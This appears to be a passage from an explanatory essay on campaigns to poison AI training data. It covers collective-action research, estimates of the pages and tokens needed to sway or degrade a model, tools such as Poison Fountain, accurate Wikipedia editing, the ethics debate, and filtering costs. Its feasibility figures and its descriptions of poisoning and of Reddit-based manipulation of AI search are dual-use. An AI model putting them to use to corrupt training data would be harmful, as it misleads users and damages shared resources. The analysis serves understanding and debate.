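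The formula is a version of *f*/(*f* + *t*), used earlier for false and true statements about the museum. By the same formula, if only a third of a group's members make the edit correctly, the group is effectively a third of its size, and if two groups use the same mark for different skills, each counts against the other. Earlier work had covered only perfect coordination, so *Sync or Sink* (2025) provides guarantees for groups whose members make mistakes. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found that a group's size had a significant effect in experiments with language-model classifiers and recommender systems.

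Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* that real campaigns usually consist of several groups with different methods and goals. They derived limits on a group's influence that the group can calculate without knowing everything about the others, and checked these limits on classifiers trained on synthetic and US census data. Large groups also suffer from free-riding, since members benefit from a successful campaign whether or not they worked on it. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found that small groups with similar members overcame such problems more easily.

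These studies mostly concern classifiers trained on a platform's own data, where a few hundred people can be a noticeable share. In pretraining, what a group can achieve depends much more on its aim. If five pages give the museum's closing day correctly and 20 protesters each publish a page with the same wrong day, the formula gives 0.8 for the wrong answer. If all 46,000 followers of r/poisonai each published a page denying a fact that 100,000 pages state correctly, the false version would reach only 0.32. In practice the result would probably be lower, because cleaning would remove near-copies and poor pages.

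Making a model worse overall is far harder. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of Llama 3's training data would take 15 billion tokens. Each of the 46,000 followers would have to write about 326,000 tokens, the length of two to three novels, and get all of it past the filters. Poison Fountain could generate that much text automatically, but crawlers would have to collect about nine million documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. That is 16,000 times as many as Zhang and colleagues found in Common Crawl, though AI companies also run their own crawlers, so the real number of collected pages is unknown.

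Members of r/poisonai usually post unrelated jokes, so most of their posts can't reinforce the same false claim. The rabies story was an exception because many members repeated it.

### Changing models with true statements

Some campaigners try to influence models without deceiving anybody. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a volunteer group, add sourced facts about animal welfare to Wikipedia articles, such as those about fast-food chains. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), one of whom belongs to the group, studied 125 of its edits in *Small edits, large models*.

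They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 118 passages from the edits and 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages. They estimated how much each passage had affected the model's predictions on questions about animal welfare. In all five runs, the ten most influential passages came from the group's edits. On other questions about the same companies, the group's passages ranked no higher than expected by chance.

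Brazilek and colleagues conclude that a small editing campaign measurably shapes how language models handle its subject, but their experiment supports a weaker claim. The group's passages made up half of the fine-tuning data but would be a tiny fraction of pretraining data. The comparison passages weren't about animal welfare, so any text on the subject might have had the same effect. The researchers also measured predictions, not what a chatbot tells its users. Still, the method has a practical advantage over poisoning, because neither Wikipedia's editors nor an AI company has a reason to remove accurate, sourced text.

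### The dispute over whether poisoning is right

Many supporters base their case on consent. Both bloggers argue that robots.txt can't protect their work because AI companies ignore it. In *Data Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), Agnew, Jiang and colleagues argue that resistance is justified when AI companies hold much more power than the people they affect and those people want to protect themselves from harm. They were defending hidden text that stops an already trained model from extracting personal information, but their reasoning can also apply to training. They concede that people with "reprehensible views" can use the same tactics. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) calls data poisoning an approximate response to unequal data ownership, data exploitation and privacy violations.

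Other supporters care more about pay and jobs. Wilkowski summarises an article in The Conversation that describes poisoning as civil disobedience, in the tradition of strikes, boycotts and Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat. The article cites an estimate that generative AI threatens nearly 2.5 million jobs in Britain. Wilkowski doubts that most of these methods count as resistance. He argues that tools that protect one artist's pictures or attack one user's chatbot do not change the AI industry, and that companies can update their systems.

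Some programmers compare poisoning to copy protection, since a company that pays for data gets the clean version and one that takes it without asking gets the poison. That would give companies a reason to pay, but Poison Fountain doesn't offer clean data to those that do. Its supporters want to slow AI down because they consider it dangerous, and a member told The Register that regulation can't stop a technology that has already spread worldwide. If AI threatens humanity, even a short delay might be valuable. But a model that has learned from faulty code may simply write worse software, which hospitals and banks could still use.

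The main objection is that poisoning often harms people who had no part in collecting the data. For example, someone who asks a search engine whether the president is alive may get a false answer, even though they never scraped a website. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage". The objection is stronger for some methods than for others. A believable lie about medicine can hurt someone even if no model repeats it, while a clearly labelled nonsense page doesn't directly mislead human visitors.

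Poisoning can also damage resources that many people share. When a programmer removes an answer from Stack Overflow, other programmers lose it too. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports on research in which a short text in one comment could lead AI systems to recommend spam or scams. The article questions whether the volunteers who run Reddit communities and edit Wikipedia can keep up with such manipulation. Much of it comes from companies promoting products, and protesters would add to it.

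Public scientific datasets are a similar shared resource. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) examines how poisoning them could lead AI systems that do research to produce fraudulent results on a large scale. The researchers kept their poisoned data off the public internet and wrote that they don't advocate such poisoning "under any circumstances".

### Is a higher cleaning bill enough?

A campaign might still achieve something even if it only makes training data more expensive to clean. *Poisoning Well* takes this view, since even nonsense that never affects a model uses up crawlers' resources. If collecting pages without permission became expensive enough, buying text from its authors might be cheaper. Some supporters also hope that companies would build more careful crawlers that don't repeatedly download the same pages at the website owner's expense.

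The usual reply is that public methods are the easiest to filter. Anyone can collect Poison Fountain's output and train a detector on it, much as Foerster and colleagues did with protected pictures. A company can exclude r/poisonai from its training data by name, but that wouldn't remove copies on sites like WKNA49. A blogger's homemade method is harder to recognise, but it affects only a few pages. None of this proves that a detector for Poison Fountain would work well. StarCoder2's cleaning steps let most of the faulty code through, but they weren't designed to catch it.

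The extra cost is probably small for a leading company. Penedo and colleagues needed about 6,000 hours on a leading AI chip to run FineWeb-Edu's classifier over all of FineWeb. At three dollars an hour, another classifier of that size would cost about $18,000 to run, plus the work of building it. A company that spends billions on AI wouldn't change its plans over that, and it can also afford to license text. The cost would matter more to university groups and small developers. They often rely on public datasets like FineWeb, so a campaign against the largest companies could do more harm to their smaller competitors.
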